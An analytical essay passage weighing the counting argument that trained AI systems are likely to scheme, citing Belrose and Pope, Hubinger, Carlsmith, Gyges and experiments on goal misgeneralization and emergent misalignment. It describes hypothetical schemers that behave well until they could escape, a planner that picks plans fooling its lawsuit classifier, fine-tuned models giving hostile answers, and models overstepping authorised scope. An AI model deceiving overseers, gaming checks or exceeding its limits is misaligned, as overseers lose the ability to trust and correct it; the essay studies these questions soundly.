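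A defender could answer that indifference applies only to whatever explains the other facts, as the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we can be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions, and the comparison with addition fails. Belrose and Pope reply that this treats a goal as a separate part that someone could swap while the rest of the system stayed the same. Such flexibility is inefficient, because the system would have to keep information that is useless for its current task. They think a goal is usually just a convenient summary of how a system behaves.

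They give the example of a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one that fools the classifier, such as a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. The example shows that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it cunningly, but not that this will also be true of systems trained on long tasks that reward cunning. Cunning may not require a separate component for goals either, since job applicants and politicians misrepresent their motives and nobody has found such a component in the human brain.

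Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Removing one argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low, so it has to depend on their brief argument that training disfavours scheming. They say that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. This is relevant, but they leave the detailed evidence to a later essay.

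### Counting weight settings instead

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had argued that deceptive systems are likely, agreed that counting functions is unsound but said the argument should count algorithms or weight settings instead. Under that count, a simple rule is more likely than a table of memorised answers, because simple functions tend to occupy a large volume of weight space. The count therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise, and Hubinger saw no reason why its success with addition should weaken the case for using it to predict deception.

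Critics answered that nobody has carried out this count for schemers. With functions or goals, it is at least clear why there might be more schemers, but the claim that more weight settings produce schemers is empirical and could easily be false. They added that Hubinger's formal examples involved idealised programs, and that the results may not carry over to networks trained by gradient descent. Hubinger conceded that he had no airtight proof and that it is hard to reason from the low-level properties of networks to something like deception. In an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he had also said that researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well. He therefore considered two scenarios separately, one in which the outcome depends heavily on the path that training takes and one in which it doesn't.

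A small calculation shows what the missing count would have to settle. Carlsmith notes that if a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any one of them. Suppose an honest system must point to one particular concept, while a schemer can point to any of them but needs $m$ extra bits for the machinery of scheming. If all else is equal and settings count by volume, then

$$\frac{\text{volume of schemers}}{\text{volume of honest systems}} = \frac{2^{-m}}{2^{-50}} = 2^{50-m}.$$

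Schemers have about a million times the volume of honest systems when $m=30$, but only about a millionth when $m=70$. Carlsmith regards the 50 bits as negligible because they are a tiny part of a trillion-weight model's capacity. That is reasonable if training favours simple goals only to save space, but if it favours regions in proportion to their volume, 50 bits correspond to a factor of about $10^{15}$.

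Nobody knows $m$, and it may depend on what else the system can do. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that anyone who asks about a powerful general AI is already assuming that it can plan and deceive, so the machinery for scheming is already there. In a program that begins "the goal is", whatever bits follow could then serve as the goal. The commenter accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but suspects that this matters little. The commenter also doubts that present models can scheme in this way at all. If they can't, the count gives almost no evidence about them.

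### What it means to pick at random

Even counting weight settings requires deciding how much each setting counts. Bertrand's paradox shows how much can depend on such a decision. The problem is to find the probability that a randomly chosen chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
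|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | The point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | The point is inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

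Each method treats a different quantity as uniformly random, and none is more correct than the others until we specify how the chord is produced. Critics of goal counting say the same is true of a "random" goal. We could spread our uncertainty evenly over goals, programs, weight settings or training runs, and get a different answer each time.

Defenders reply that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare under almost every reasonable one. A measure that made them common would have to contain a lot of very specific information. This is a good reply to Bertrand's paradox taken alone. The three answers about the chord differ by at most a factor of two, which would be trivial if only one goal in $10^{1000}$ were friendly.

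But other changes of measure are far larger. If we give equal weight to every function that fits the training problems, fewer than one in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$ adds correctly, yet training finds such functions. Training also puts a lot of specific information into the network, which is the exception the defenders allow. One defender illustrated his view with invented numbers. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in $10^{9999}$, then raised it to about 20% for one built by pre-training on human text, and perhaps 50% after post-training. On those numbers, almost the whole estimate comes from beliefs about training rather than from the original count.

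Similarly, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet most animals that intelligent do have legs, because evolution selected for moving on land. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up training that makes "doesn't harm people" a similarly common result, and the number of possible legless animals doesn't help answer that.

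### Minds that engineers can reach

Gyges likens goal counting to creationist calculations that put the odds of a working protein at one in $10^{77}$ or $10^{150}$. Creationists conclude that nature could never produce one, and on Gyges's reading, people who expect doom similarly conclude that engineers could never produce an AI that doesn't kill everyone. Both treat a cumulative search as if it were a single random draw.

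Gyges argues that the only part of mind space that matters is the part engineers can reach from existing systems. They train models on data that people produced, and each new model resembles earlier ones, which researchers can study. A civil engineer doesn't have to list every arrangement of steel and concrete to know whether a bridge will stand. Gyges also thinks Yudkowsky is inconsistent in recommending genetic enhancement of human intelligence instead. That plan makes sense only if careful changes to a known kind of mind usually turn out well, and Gyges thinks the same could be true of AI.

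The comparison with evolution has two weaknesses. Selection finds whatever it selects for, which may not be what anyone wanted. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.78 children per woman in 2022. The creationist is also wrong about something that has already happened, while the prediction about superintelligence can't yet be checked against a real one because nobody has built it.

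Gyges concedes that some training targets, such as pure mathematics, contain almost nothing about human values, and that a system trained only on those would be hard to steer towards human values. Developers could also misjudge how large a step they are taking. Gyges concludes that an incautious developer could cause a disaster, but that nobody can show by counting possible minds that disaster is inevitable.

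### Evidence on the goals that training produces

Experiments can test the premises directly. Langosco and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. This confirms that several goals can fit the same training data, and that training may produce one the designer didn't intend.

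It is also evidence against a random draw, because the agent learned a simple rule that a person could have guessed, when astronomically many strange rules would have fitted the same data. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. To use that remedy, a designer has to notice which two goals the data fail to separate. It would help less against a schemer, which would collect the coin wherever it was for as long as that served its plans.

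Language models can learn something much broader than their training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

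A follow-up by Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why this happens. They trained models on bad medical advice, and had to add a penalty for changing behaviour on other topics to get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The generally harmful model achieved a lower training error than this narrow one for the same amount of change to the weights. When they removed the penalty, the narrow model drifted towards the general one.

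These results are evidence against the pessimistic counting argument, because if training drew at random from the functions that fit the examples, the models' answers on other topics would be nonsense. Instead, the models learned a coherent and recognisable kind of bad character, presumably because pre-training had already made it easy to represent. The results are also evidence against easy optimism, because the preference for simple, general solutions here favoured behaviour that nobody wanted. This is a clear exception to Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as humans want. The models also gave their harmful answers openly, so the experiments are not evidence of scheming.

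Developers can correct some of these failures. Moving the coin around fixed the game-playing agent, and further fine-tuning on harmless examples can reverse emergent misalignment. Both remedies support Gyges's assumption that engineers can steer a model away from a bad disposition once they know about it. But they can't show how many dispositions go unnoticed, and a schemer's would be among the hardest to notice because testers can't try every input.

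Even a failure that testers notice may reveal little about a model's goals. Suppose a developer found before release that a new model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. That would be evidence against the premise that training dependably produces the intended behaviour, but only weak evidence about hidden goals, since rewarding a model for finishing tasks may also lead it to overstep its limits.
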